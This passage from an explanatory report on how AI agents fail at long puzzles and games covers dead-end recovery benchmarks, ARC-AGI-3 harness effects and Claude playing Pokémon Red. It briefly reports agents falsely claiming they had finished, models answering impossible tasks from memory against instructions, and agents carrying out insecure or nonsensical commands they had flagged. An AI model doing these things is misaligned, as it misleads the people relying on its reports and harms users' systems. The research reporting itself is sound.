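The team then repeated all 24 runs, this time telling Sol that the puzzle could not be completed by playing on and that recovery was necessary. Sol recovered in 23. Also naming the restart button did not help further, as Sol recovered in 22. Sol did not restart on any of 12 boards that were still winnable, so it was not restarting whenever it met difficulty.

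These results suggest that Sol could find and use the restart button. It usually failed to conclude that the board was lost, which is a failure of self-assessment. However, the message also told Sol that it needed to recover. A message that only described the position, such as "no hole is free", would have better tested whether Sol could reach that conclusion itself.

An agent can reasonably blame the first rejected move on a missed click, but after a few rejections it should suspect that the board can no longer be won. Suppose that a click on a winnable board fails one time in ten, and that the agent initially gives the board a 1% chance of being unwinnable. After three rejected moves in a row, that chance should rise to about 91%, because three independent misses would happen only once in a thousand tries. The evidence is weaker if the agent's aim is consistently off, since one miss would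 then make others more likely. An agent can check its aim by clicking on something that should respond.

Some models recovered much more often than others. In a smaller follow-up with six dead ends per model, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered from none without help and from five with the message. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered from five without help and from all six with it. Terra was a weaker player than Sol overall, so recognising a dead end seems partly separate from skill at the puzzle.

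None of the three models recovered in 27 five-minute runs of Nut and Bolt, with or without the message. But in the main evaluation, which included more models and allowed runs of up to an hour, agents restarted or undid moves after 80 of the 83 Nut and Bolt attempts that reached a dead end. The failures in the five-minute runs therefore don't show that agents can never recover in this game, and the short time limit or the harness may be partly responsible for them.

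Some agents made the opposite mistake and quit while they still had time. Terra ended all nine of its unsuccessful runs without code, typically after about 17 minutes, even though it had been told that repeated failure was not a reason to stop. After 15 minutes it had completed more levels than Qwen3.8 Flash, but Qwen3.8 Flash kept playing and finished ahead. Zhang and colleagues also count a run as an early exit if the agent falsely claimed to have finished, so not all of these exits were decisions to give up.

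### Restarting and losing again

A restart gives the agent a winnable board, but the GPT-5.6 models usually made it unwinnable again. Sol recovered in 45 of the runs in which it received the message, whether or not the message named the restart button. In 34 of those 45 runs, it then made the board unwinnable again, usually within about two minutes. It had made visible progress first in 29 of the 34. The other 11 runs also ended with the level unfinished.

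The next experiment tested whether remembering a failure helps. Zhang and colleagues restarted levels that agents had lost. Some agents started with no history, some kept the record of the failed attempt, and some had a summary that an agent had written about what went wrong. None of the 126 retries completed the level. In 79% of them, the agent reached the same dead end as before, and agents with the full record did so at least as often as agents with no history.

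The summaries help explain why. In all 24 summaries from the main experiment, the agents blamed missed clicks or missing screenshots. None of them mentioned that the free holes had run out, and 15 told the next agent to continue with the plan that had just failed. Some of the records stopped before the final position, so the agent writing the summary could not always see the dead end, but the holes were already visibly full in several of those records.

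This is evidence against the idea that an agent will learn from its failures simply by keeping notes on them. Good notes might still help, but no agent received any. Giving agents a note such as "you filled the last hole before a board was free" would have tested this. If they still repeated the mistake, weak planning would be a much more likely cause than lost information.

The lack of completed levels is weaker evidence than it looks. Each retry lasted at most five minutes, and none of Sol's 72 runs from the original dead ends had more than 24 actions. The 16-move solution to the first Hard level needs about 32 clicks, because each move takes one click to pick up a screw and another to place it. At that pace, even an agent that played perfectly might not have finished the level in time. But the time limit can't explain why agents kept returning to the same dead end.

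### Knowing the rules

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents also lose because nobody has told them the rules. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card that stated each game's rules but no strategy. They also questioned Sol during play, without adding its answers to the record it played from. With the card, the share of rules Sol could state correctly by the end rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%.

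Doubling Sol's knowledge of the rules would probably have helped more if ignorance of them were the main problem. Weak planning fits the result better, since a player can know that a screw needs an empty hole and still not foresee that filling the last one will end the level. Poor perception also fits, because a rule card doesn't help an agent that misreads the board. The gain itself is uncertain, because the card raised completion by only three percentage points in a second version of the experiment, in which a program handled the menus and moved Sol on to each new level.

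The harness may have mattered more than the card. Sol completed about 85% of levels in the main evaluation without code, but only 50% in the rule experiment without the card. The main harness kept the whole history until the context window filled up, while the experimental one kept at most 12 recent turns and four images, with summaries of earlier play. The harnesses also differed in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole gap, but losing information could have made Sol play worse throughout these experiments.

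The experiments also used only GPT-5.6 models, so they can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would recover from a dead end or learn from a better note. Astra failed the fourth Hard level five times in the same way, which suggests that it has some of the same weakness, although it eventually solved the level.

### Impossible tasks outside puzzles

An agent at work can also face a task it cannot complete. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created such tasks in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* by taking away tools. They started with 2,327 tasks from four existing benchmarks, each with a fixed set of tools, such as a function for looking up a customer's account. Three models attempted the tasks, and the team identified the tools that appeared in every successful solution. Removing those tools left 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. Two people checked a sample of 283 and agreed that about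 95% were impossible.

The instructions told each model to decide whether the task was possible before attempting it, and to reply "STOP" if a necessary tool was missing. Cheng and colleagues measured how often each model went ahead when it should have stopped. This false-continue rate was 23.5% for GPT-5.5 and 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, the highest of the nine models. On long customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to stop 99% of the time.

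Models that completed more ordinary tasks weren't always better at stopping when a task was impossible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more ordinary tasks than any other model, about 60%, but failed to stop on 55% of the impossible ones. GPT-5.5 completed only about 51% of ordinary tasks but was much better at stopping. Larger models weren't reliably better at stopping either. The largest Llama 3.1 model failed to stop more often than the next largest.

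In this study, failing to stop was often different from continuing to play a game that could no longer be won. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a model had apparently completed an impossible task, and in 91 of them the model had answered directly without using any of the required tools. They suspect that some models remembered answers from published benchmarks. For every model and benchmark, the study's count of these apparent successes is also identical to its count of failures to stop, so the figures don't distinguish a lucky or remembered answer from a futile attempt. A model that answers from memory has broken its instructions, but it hasn't necessarily misjudged whether it can answer.

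The problem was smaller when one model planned the task and listed the abilities it required, and another carried out the plan. Qwen3.5-122B failed to stop on 58% of impossible tasks when it worked alone, but on about 3% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. This suggests that models can often spot a missing tool if they have to think about requirements first, much as Claude found the right method for Sotala's puzzle after a general question. However, Cheng and colleagues tested the pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that always refused would have scored perfectly. The pairs may have become more cautious without getting better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones.

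The test also required a yes-or-no decision, so a model that rated success as certain and one that rated it as unlikely but worth trying could both go ahead. Asking for a probability would separate these cases. If a model's predictions are accurate, it should succeed on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance.

### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Agents sometimes recognise that a request makes no sense and carry it out anyway. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on computer tasks in a simulated Linux desktop. Thirty of the tasks had contradictory or impossible goals, such as protecting confidential files by giving every user full access to them, or creating a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk.

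On these 30 tasks, the models showed an intention to pursue the goal blindly 87% of the time on average. The rate was 70% for Claude Opus 4 and about 97% for GPT-5. They fully carried out the undesired action in only 29% of cases, partly because many of the tasks were impossible.

The rates do not measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues discarded tasks that did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also used a language model to judge the runs. When people checked 16 runs by GPT-4.1 on these tasks, they disagreed with three of the ten that the judge had flagged, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

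The agents' written reasoning shows that they sometimes recognized a problem and went ahead anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the 20,000 GB partition was unrealistic, but continued because the user had asked for it. o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to the files was insecure and suggested a safer setting, but still entered the insecure command. In Bolt Unscrew, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always restarted once it knew that the board was lost. This may be because restarting still served the goal Sol had been given, while refusing to create the partition would have meant disobeying the user.

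Shayegani and colleagues also added an instruction to pause before each step and consider whether to proceed. On the contradictory and impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 70% to 13%, while GPT-5's fell from about 97% to 63%. Opus 4 could evidently recognise most of these problems when prompted to look for them, but GPT-5 still went ahead in most cases despite the instruction.

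## Unfamiliar games without instructions

An agent playing Bolt Unscrew knows from the start that it has to complete each level, even if it doesn't know the rules. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 handmade games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player starts without knowing the goal, the rules or what the controls do. The player has to find these out by trying things, then use that knowledge on later levels of the same game.

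The best language models scored below 1% when the games came out, and eight months later several scored above 97%. Some of the rise came from better models and some from harnesses that let the models remember more. ARC Prize has run one model on the same games with two harnesses, which helps to distinguish failures caused by lost information from those caused by poor reasoning.

### How the games work

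The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out words, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green meaning "go". A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects can collide, shapes have symmetries and some things on the screen pursue goals.

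The first level of each game is easy and shows the player how the game responds. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with the earlier ones, so a player who misunderstood the first level can struggle on the second.

Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its prize competition. These hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, which limits how much a developer can gain by training a model on the public ones.

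Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

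### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success. The human baseline for a level, h, is the median number of actions taken by only those testers who completed it. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores (h/a)², capped at 115%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An unfinished level earns nothing, and high efficiency on a few levels can't make up for failing the rest. To save money, ARC Prize stops a run when the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

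A very low score means that a model has barely started the games. If a model completed only the first level of every five-level game, using twice as many actions as the human baseline, it would score 1.7%. Middling scores are harder to interpret. A model that completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%, but a model that played some games perfectly and completed no levels in others could get the same score.

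### What 160 replays showed

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%. On 1 May 2026, ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of how the next models failed. It covered 160 replays and the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private games, but the replays came from the public ones.

The team wrote a winning strategy for each game and had two AI coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with it. A person then checked the findings. The study sorts the failures into three types.

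The most common failure was to understand what an action did without understanding the game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never worked out how to combine these actions to paint the target, and it scored 0%.

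The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as a version of *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. It spent its moves testing ideas from *Breakout* and scored 0%. In other runs the models guessed *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Sokoban* and *Pong*. This closely resembles Ruthenis's template account, in which a model solves the most similar problem it has stored. However, a person might also start by guessing that ls20 resembles *Breakout*. The harm comes from keeping the guess when the game doesn't respond as *Breakout* would, which is as much a failure of self-assessment as of generalisation.

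In other cases a model won a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported the active character. The belief was false but worked well enough on that level, and winning made it look better supported than it was. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on each target to try to fill it and never recovered.

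According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas but struggled to settle on any. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, Opus 4.7 identified the mirror effect by its fourth step and cleared the first level. On the second level, it eventually discovered that the mirror's axis could move, but then invented rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirror effect but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was. A model like Opus 4.7 would probably benefit from testing its theory before relying on it, whereas GPT-5.5 needed to turn a good idea into a plan.

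The evidence for this contrast is limited. ARC Prize gives examples of each failure but doesn't say how often each one occurred, though other researchers could count them using the replays and analysis package it has released. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" that prompted it to describe its thinking. This prompting may have changed how it played.

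### From under 1% to nearly 100%

Scores rose slowly at first. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% at the start of June. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it interpreted the games as objects and systems, while Opus 4.7 had interpreted them as pictures, and it succeeded on early levels but still committed to a wrong sub-goal. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%.

On 24 July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test it only at its "high" reasoning setting, which is below the maximum. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 matched or beat human efficiency on four of those five games and translated some tasks into algebra, writing its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning.

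GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Many reports compared Sol's score with the 99.9% instead. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still a very large gain in one summer.

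Astra kept unusually compact notes. In one game it recorded the turn number, its coordinates, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing, in one short line. In others it wrote the rules and its next moves in a shorthand it invented for each game. With OpenAI's context tools, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected even a model able to solve these games to need far more exploration than a person. The finding suggests that the hard part is working out the rules and the goal. In LongPuzzleBench, however, teaching GPT-5.6 Sol the rules barely raised the share of levels it completed. This may be because an ARC-AGI-3 player can often undo a move and isn't given any rules to lose track of. The difference may also come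 from the models, since the LongPuzzleBench experiment didn't include Astra.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. It gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness, so it isn't clear which of Astra's two results to compare them with.

Many newer models still do badly. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the model infers a pattern from a few fixed examples. A model can evidently be good at finding a rule in examples chosen for it without being good at finding one by experiment.

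### Memory and reasoning

Astra played the same set of games for both scores, so the gap between them must come mostly from the harness. OpenAI had described the problem in July, when it tried to explain Sol's low score. The standard harness kept Sol's replies, which could include notes, but threw away its private reasoning after every action. Sol had a record of its actions without the reasoning behind them, and had to work out the game again at each turn.

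The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, about 42 frames would fill the record. Many levels take more frames than that, and a player on the third level could no longer see how the first one had worked.

OpenAI then ran Sol in a setup that kept its private reasoning and summarised older history instead of dropping it (a process called compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later ran Astra with the same two features and found a larger gain. ARC Prize calls this setup the Provider Adapter harness and tested it at six levels of reasoning effort.

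| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the standard harness, perhaps because Astra had to reconstruct so much at every turn. It made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, but the scores there are all close to 100%, so harder games might still have shown a benefit.

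The standard harness also left many games unfinished. ARC Prize reports that both harnesses solved 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six reasoning-effort levels, there were 480 combinations. The Provider Adapter scored close to 100% at every level on the semi-private games, so the standard harness probably failed to finish well over half of the total. Wasted moves alone can't explain such a large gap between the harnesses.

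Oddly, Astra did better on the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't think privately has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at "low" Astra did some of its thinking in private reasoning, which the harness deletes. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, but reading the notes from both sets of runs would be a simple way to check this explanation.

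This is good evidence that lost information caused many of Astra's failures on the standard harness, but it doesn't show which information mattered. Retained reasoning preserves a model's conclusions, while compaction preserves a summary of what happened, and neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize published scores with only one of them enabled. At the "none" setting, there should have been little private reasoning to retain, yet the gap was still more than 60 points, so compaction may explain much of the gap at that setting.

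Memory and reasoning are also hard to separate in principle, because some of what the model loses is its own reasoning, such as a plan that took thousands of words to work out. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness was unfamiliar to them, which may explain some of the gap. A model trained to write all its notes in its visible output might have lost less.

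Better memory can't explain the whole rise, though. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra reached nearly 100% on the harder semi-private ones with the same kind of help. Astra also scored far higher than Sol on the standard harness. It must have been better at discovering rules, using what it remembered, or playing games like these.

The last possibility is difficult to rule out. A developer can generate thousands of games in the style of the public ones, train a model on them and raise its score without making it better at unfamiliar problems. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns about this, and reports signs that earlier ARC puzzles had found their way into training data. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, had used the correct number for each colour in those puzzles although its prompt didn't mention which numbers stood for which colours.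 ARC Prize reports no such sign for Astra. Games with a different design, made only after a model's release, would be a fairer test.

Poor perception is probably a smaller cause of these failures. The models read each frame as text, and a grid of more than 4,000 symbols is awkward to read. But a harness from Duke University, which let Opus 4.6 search its own history with Python code, raised its score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1% without changing the model. ARC Prize concludes that reading the frames wasn't what held models back, which is convincing for this game. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness, so it's unclear whether poor perception or poor reasoning caused that failure.

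The harness may also explain some of the contrast between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may have seemed unable to settle on a theory because the harness did not retain its reasons for choosing one. Opus 4.7 may have had an advantage, as The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had. Running both models again with their reasoning retained would show whether the difference in style remains.

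ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a common test for every company's models, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its customers. ARC Prize has published both kinds of score since September, and the two together are more useful for understanding why agents fail than either is alone.

### Togelius and the unseen game

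Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who has long studied AI and games, thinks that success at games has given a misleading picture of AI. In a paper, he and his colleagues argue that most famous game-playing systems mastered one game each and can fail after a small change to its rules or appearance. Language models are more flexible, but they predict "almost certain failure" when one plays a game it hasn't seen, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes Togelius as saying "They absolutely suck. All of them" after he updated an older benchmark of many games so that language models could play it.

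According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, language models struggle with unfamiliar games because they learn from text and have seen few records of what happens when a player acts in a game. When they do well at a famous game, they often depend on software built for that game, which reads the screen, manages memory and carries out moves. The article describes programming as the exception because it works like a game with clear rules and quick feedback, and models have trained on it extensively.

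The launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit this view well, but later scores don't. Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games with a harness that gave it no tools and no advice about any game. The Provider Adapter isn't specific to these games either, since it uses features that OpenAI offers to any developer. "Almost certain failure" no longer describes the best models on small games like these, though it still describes many weaker ones.

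His explanation may have been more accurate than his prediction. If models failed because they had little experience of acting and seeing the result, training them on such experience should help, and developers may have done that. The new skill might then extend only to games that resemble the training material.

Togelius's proposed test is much harder than ARC-AGI-3. A system would have to play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no earlier training on them, and learn each in about the time a person needs, which could be tens of hours. Testers who finished an ARC-AGI-3 game typically took about eight minutes. The games also have fixed rules, a definite way to win and no time pressure. ARC Prize says they don't capture the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

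Popular games would be easier in one way, because they use familiar signs such as keys, doors and health bars that ARC Prize deliberately removed. OpenAI points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel to a well-known one, so Sol may already have known many of its rules, and one win doesn't show that it could succeed across 100 different games.

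## A year of Claude playing Pokémon Red

ARC Prize keeps most of its games hidden so that models can't have read about them. By contrast, fans have published walkthroughs of all of *Pokémon Red*, which Nintendo released in 1996. It is also much longer than ARC Prize's games. To finish it, the player must train a team of creatures, win eight badges from gym leaders, cross a cave called Victory Road, and then beat four expert trainers and a rival.

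From February 2025 to May 2026, one Claude model after another tried to finish Pokémon Red on a public livestream, Claude Plays Pokémon. The models usually had a roughly correct plan for what to do next, yet they spent weeks or months in single buildings. Viewers could read each model's reasoning as it played, and some wrote detailed accounts of what went wrong.

### How Claude played

David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, started the project in 2024. According to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* (2025), he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks. He told The Information that Claude 3.0 Sonnet couldn't get the game going, and that 3.5 Sonnet did only a little better.

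At each step, Claude received a screenshot, wrote a short paragraph of reasoning and pressed a button or two. It saw nothing between screenshots, so it couldn't watch its character walk or bump into a tree. The harness marked on each screenshot where the character could walk, and read facts such as the current location from the game's memory. Claude could also choose a square on the screen and have a navigation tool walk the character there. Claude kept its own notes, and the harness summarised older steps. A second copy of Claude, called the critic, occasionally checked whether the first one was stuck.

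Hershey tried not to help Claude too much, because programming a route through the game would have tested only whether Claude can follow instructions. He still changed the harness often. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), an account by a long-time viewer, explains that Hershey later removed the critic, some hints about the picture and much of the general advice. For Opus 4.7, he added one tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving screenshots.

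| Model | Furthest point | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three badges | Mt. Moon, and a tree it had to cut down |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | No further in the story | Team Rocket Hideout and the fourth gym |
| Opus 4.5 | Victory Road | Silph Co. (about 50,000 steps) and the Cinnabar Mansion (112,000) |
| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road, after about 30,000 steps | Boulder puzzles, for months |
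| Opus 4.7 | Finished the game in May 2026 | Leaving puzzles and coming back to them |

### False beliefs in Mt. Moon

Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 69 hours around Mt. Moon, an early cave. Viewers described one cause in the comments on Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025). The game calls the roads on both sides of the mountain Route 4. Claude knew that Route 4 led to the next city, and concluded that it could get there from the near side without crossing the cave. Whenever it wandered into the cave, it let its whole team faint, which returned it to a healing centre outside, and went back to looking for a path that didn't exist. It stopped repeating this after the critic pointed out the loop.

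Notes made such errors last longer. In the previous run, Claude's notes had filled up with false claims about its progress, and it searched the southern wall of one city until Hershey reset the game. On another occasion, Engadget reports, Claude fainted in Mt. Moon, woke up at a nearby healing centre and deleted all its notes on the cave because it thought it had got through.

Claude didn't always act on its notes, even when they were accurate. It once recorded that it had thoroughly confirmed there was no way through an eastern wall, then tried the wall again each time it saw it.

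The anonymous *Research Notes* (2025) comes closest to a controlled test from this period. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on nearly the same harness and added aids one after another. All three models were very bad at recognizing what was on the screen, and usually walked to the bed or a plant in the first room and insisted that it was the staircase. An overlay marking walls in red helped a great deal, though models still tried to walk through red squares. Without a text label giving their location, they made up a location, and even with the label they sometimes argued that it must be wrong.

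The aids for memory and planning gave mixed results. Permanent labels on the map stopped Claude from forgetting where it had seen a healing centre. Marking visited squares helped little until the author told Claude to treat the forest maze as a depth-first search, a standard programming method for exploring every branch of a maze. Claude then searched much more sensibly, although it gave up just short of the exit. As with Sotala's sliding puzzle, a hint about the method improved the results. Hand-drawn text maps probably did more harm than good.

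A critic often freed the models from loops, but occasionally it reinforced a false belief by repeating it. o3 was affected most and believed for hundreds of actions that some items were two squares to the left of their actual positions. Its better recall made this worse, because it kept remembering the original error. Claude 3.7 more readily dropped beliefs that made no sense.

The author concluded that poor navigation and difficulty telling what was true were bigger problems than memory. These are one person's impressions from a few runs, which cost about $30 per 2,000 steps. A later version of the software added automatic routes to known places and a separate agent for exploring. Its developer wrote in *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* that this "helps somewhat".

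### Why Gemini finished first

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical game, in May 2025, a year before Claude finished Red. The run took 813 hours and about 106,500 steps. An independent developer known as Joel Z built its harness, which handled more of the task than Claude's did.

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) compares the two models. Gemini received more detailed text labels than Claude, and a text map that filled in as it explored. A model that reads pixel art badly finds a written map easier to use. Gemini could also call another copy of itself to plan routes across half a map, as long as it had already explored that part. Claude's navigation tool worked only for squares on the screen, so Claude had to work out for itself how to get around anything larger.

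Joel also changed the harness during the run. Gemini was stuck in a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout and did not follow a direct instruction to stay on the right floor. On 14 April Joel added the route planner, and Gemini solved the maze. Later Claude models, which had no such tool, took months to get past the same hideout. This suggests that finding a route was a large part of the difficulty, though the planner may also have helped Gemini stay on one task.

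In mid-April, Gemini had gone nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many actions. When asked why, Joel answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." Gemini models later finished the game with weaker harnesses. By about March 2026, one of these harnesses was comparable to Claude's, although it still let the model write programs to find routes. GPT-5 had finished Red in 2025 in 6,470 steps, about a sixteenth of Gemini's total for Blue. But the harnesses differed, and a step meant something different in each, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

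### Looking without noticing

Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first Claude model to get past the hideout and the fourth gym. It could recognise doors, shops and characters that earlier models missed. Its failures at both places show why poor vision is hard to distinguish from poor reasoning.

To reach the fourth gym, the player has to cut down a tree. Opus 4.5 walked around the area for about 8,000 steps looking for a gap, and at times tried to cut through the gym's roof. It gave up, and when it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once. Once, it walked past the tree while looking for an open path, then spotted it minutes later on the way back, although the tree was equally visible both times.

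The same thing happened in the hideout, where the way forward began with two arrows on the floor to Claude's left. Claude knew that its goal was somewhere to the right. It stood at that spot dozens of times but seems to have noticed the arrows fewer than five times. At other times it mistook a grey wall for the lift it was looking for. Opus 4.5's expectations clearly affected what it reported seeing. An instruction to list everything on the screen before choosing a goal might fix that, even if a sharper picture did not.

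### Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion

In Silph Co., an office building with many floors, the player needs a Card Key to open the doors, and it lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way corner. Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in the building, compared with 29,000 on everything before it. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, the model treated items on the ground as worthless, which no other Claude model had done. It usually failed to see them, and when it did see the Card Key, it often mistook it for an unimportant character. It checked the same floors repeatedly for weeks, then picked up the key on one visit for no obvious reason.

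Claude's poor vision made the key hard to recognise, and the building was so large that Claude had trouble remembering where it had looked. Its false belief that items were worthless probably mattered most, because it gave Claude little reason to pick one up even when it saw one clearly. Nobody tested this by telling Opus 4.5 to collect every item. If it had then found the key within a few thousand steps, the main fault would have been its priorities.

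The next area, the Safari Zone, took only 8,000 steps because Opus 4.5 searched it systematically and kept good notes. But it made a planning error by leaving without the gold teeth, which it had mentioned earlier and which the player has to trade for the ability to push boulders. The error was easy to fix because, when Opus 4.5 needed that ability much later, it could use its notes to go straight back.

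In the Cinnabar Mansion, the notes made things worse. The mansion has switches that change which barriers are open, so the player has to remember what each switch did. Opus 4.5 couldn't work out which switches controlled which barriers. It wrote down wrong links, relied on them later and added more. It took 112,000 steps to find the key it needed. Silph Co. and the mansion accounted for about 70% of the run's first 230,000 steps.

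This looks like a failure of state tracking, similar to the LongPuzzleBench retries in which agents wrote summaries that blamed the wrong cause. But Opus 4.5 may also have misread the barriers, in which case even careful notes would have been wrong. A harness that listed each barrier as open or closed in text would have helped distinguish these explanations. If Opus 4.5 still got lost with an accurate list, poor vision couldn't be the explanation.

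### The dispute over the Victory Road switch

In the Victory Road cave, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open the way. Opus 4.5 had been there for only about two weeks when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Hershey restarted the game. Opus 4.6 reached the cave in about 30,000 steps, far fewer than Opus 4.5 had needed, but then stayed there for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. The later puzzles had more squares to try, so this took far longer, and Opus 4.6 began to doubt that there was a switch.

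*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* treats this as a vision problem, saying that Opus 4.6 couldn't see the switch. According to a reader who had watched the run, however, Opus 4.6 often noticed that one tile looked different and sometimes guessed that it was a switch. At other times it took the tile for an item, which it had little interest in, or dismissed it as floor decoration. It seldom thought to find the right tile before pushing the boulder, and when it did, a ladder or a possible hidden door soon distracted it.

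The reader also recalled that Opus 4.6 once wrote a note on what a switch looked like, which helped it with later switches until it deleted the note while tidying its files. If this is right, it is the best evidence in the dispute, because a written description can't help a model that can't see the tile. For at least part of the run, then, Opus 4.6 could see well enough but lacked a description of what to look for. Losing the note was a failure of memory, specifically in choosing which notes to keep.

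Opus 4.7's success seems to support the other side. It saw the switches without using the new zoom tool and got through. But a model with better vision may also reason better about what it sees, and Opus 4.7 could save screenshots, which might have replaced the kind of note Opus 4.6 deleted. Opus 4.7 still took nearly a day to realise it should keep pushing one boulder to the left, even with a switch recorded in both its notes and its screenshots.

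Both sides could be partly right, because a model that sees a tile only some of the time will dismiss it more readily. Two easy tests would have helped. Researchers could have shown Opus 4.6 a still picture of the cave and asked which tile looked unusual, or told it during play that switches are round marks on the floor. If it had picked out the switch in the picture and solved the puzzle quickly after the hint, that would have meant it could see the switches well enough.

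### Opus 4.7's win

Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes the win to a series of small improvements, with vision as the last one needed, rather than to a large advance in intelligence over Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to understand that walking in front of another trainer starts a fight, and to avoid doing so. After it lost a close final battle against the rival, it bought healing items before trying again.

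It still misread the screen at times. In Silph Co. it mistook a door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out where to use the Card Key. Earlier models might have stayed at the door for weeks, but it left, did something else, and solved the problem when it came back.

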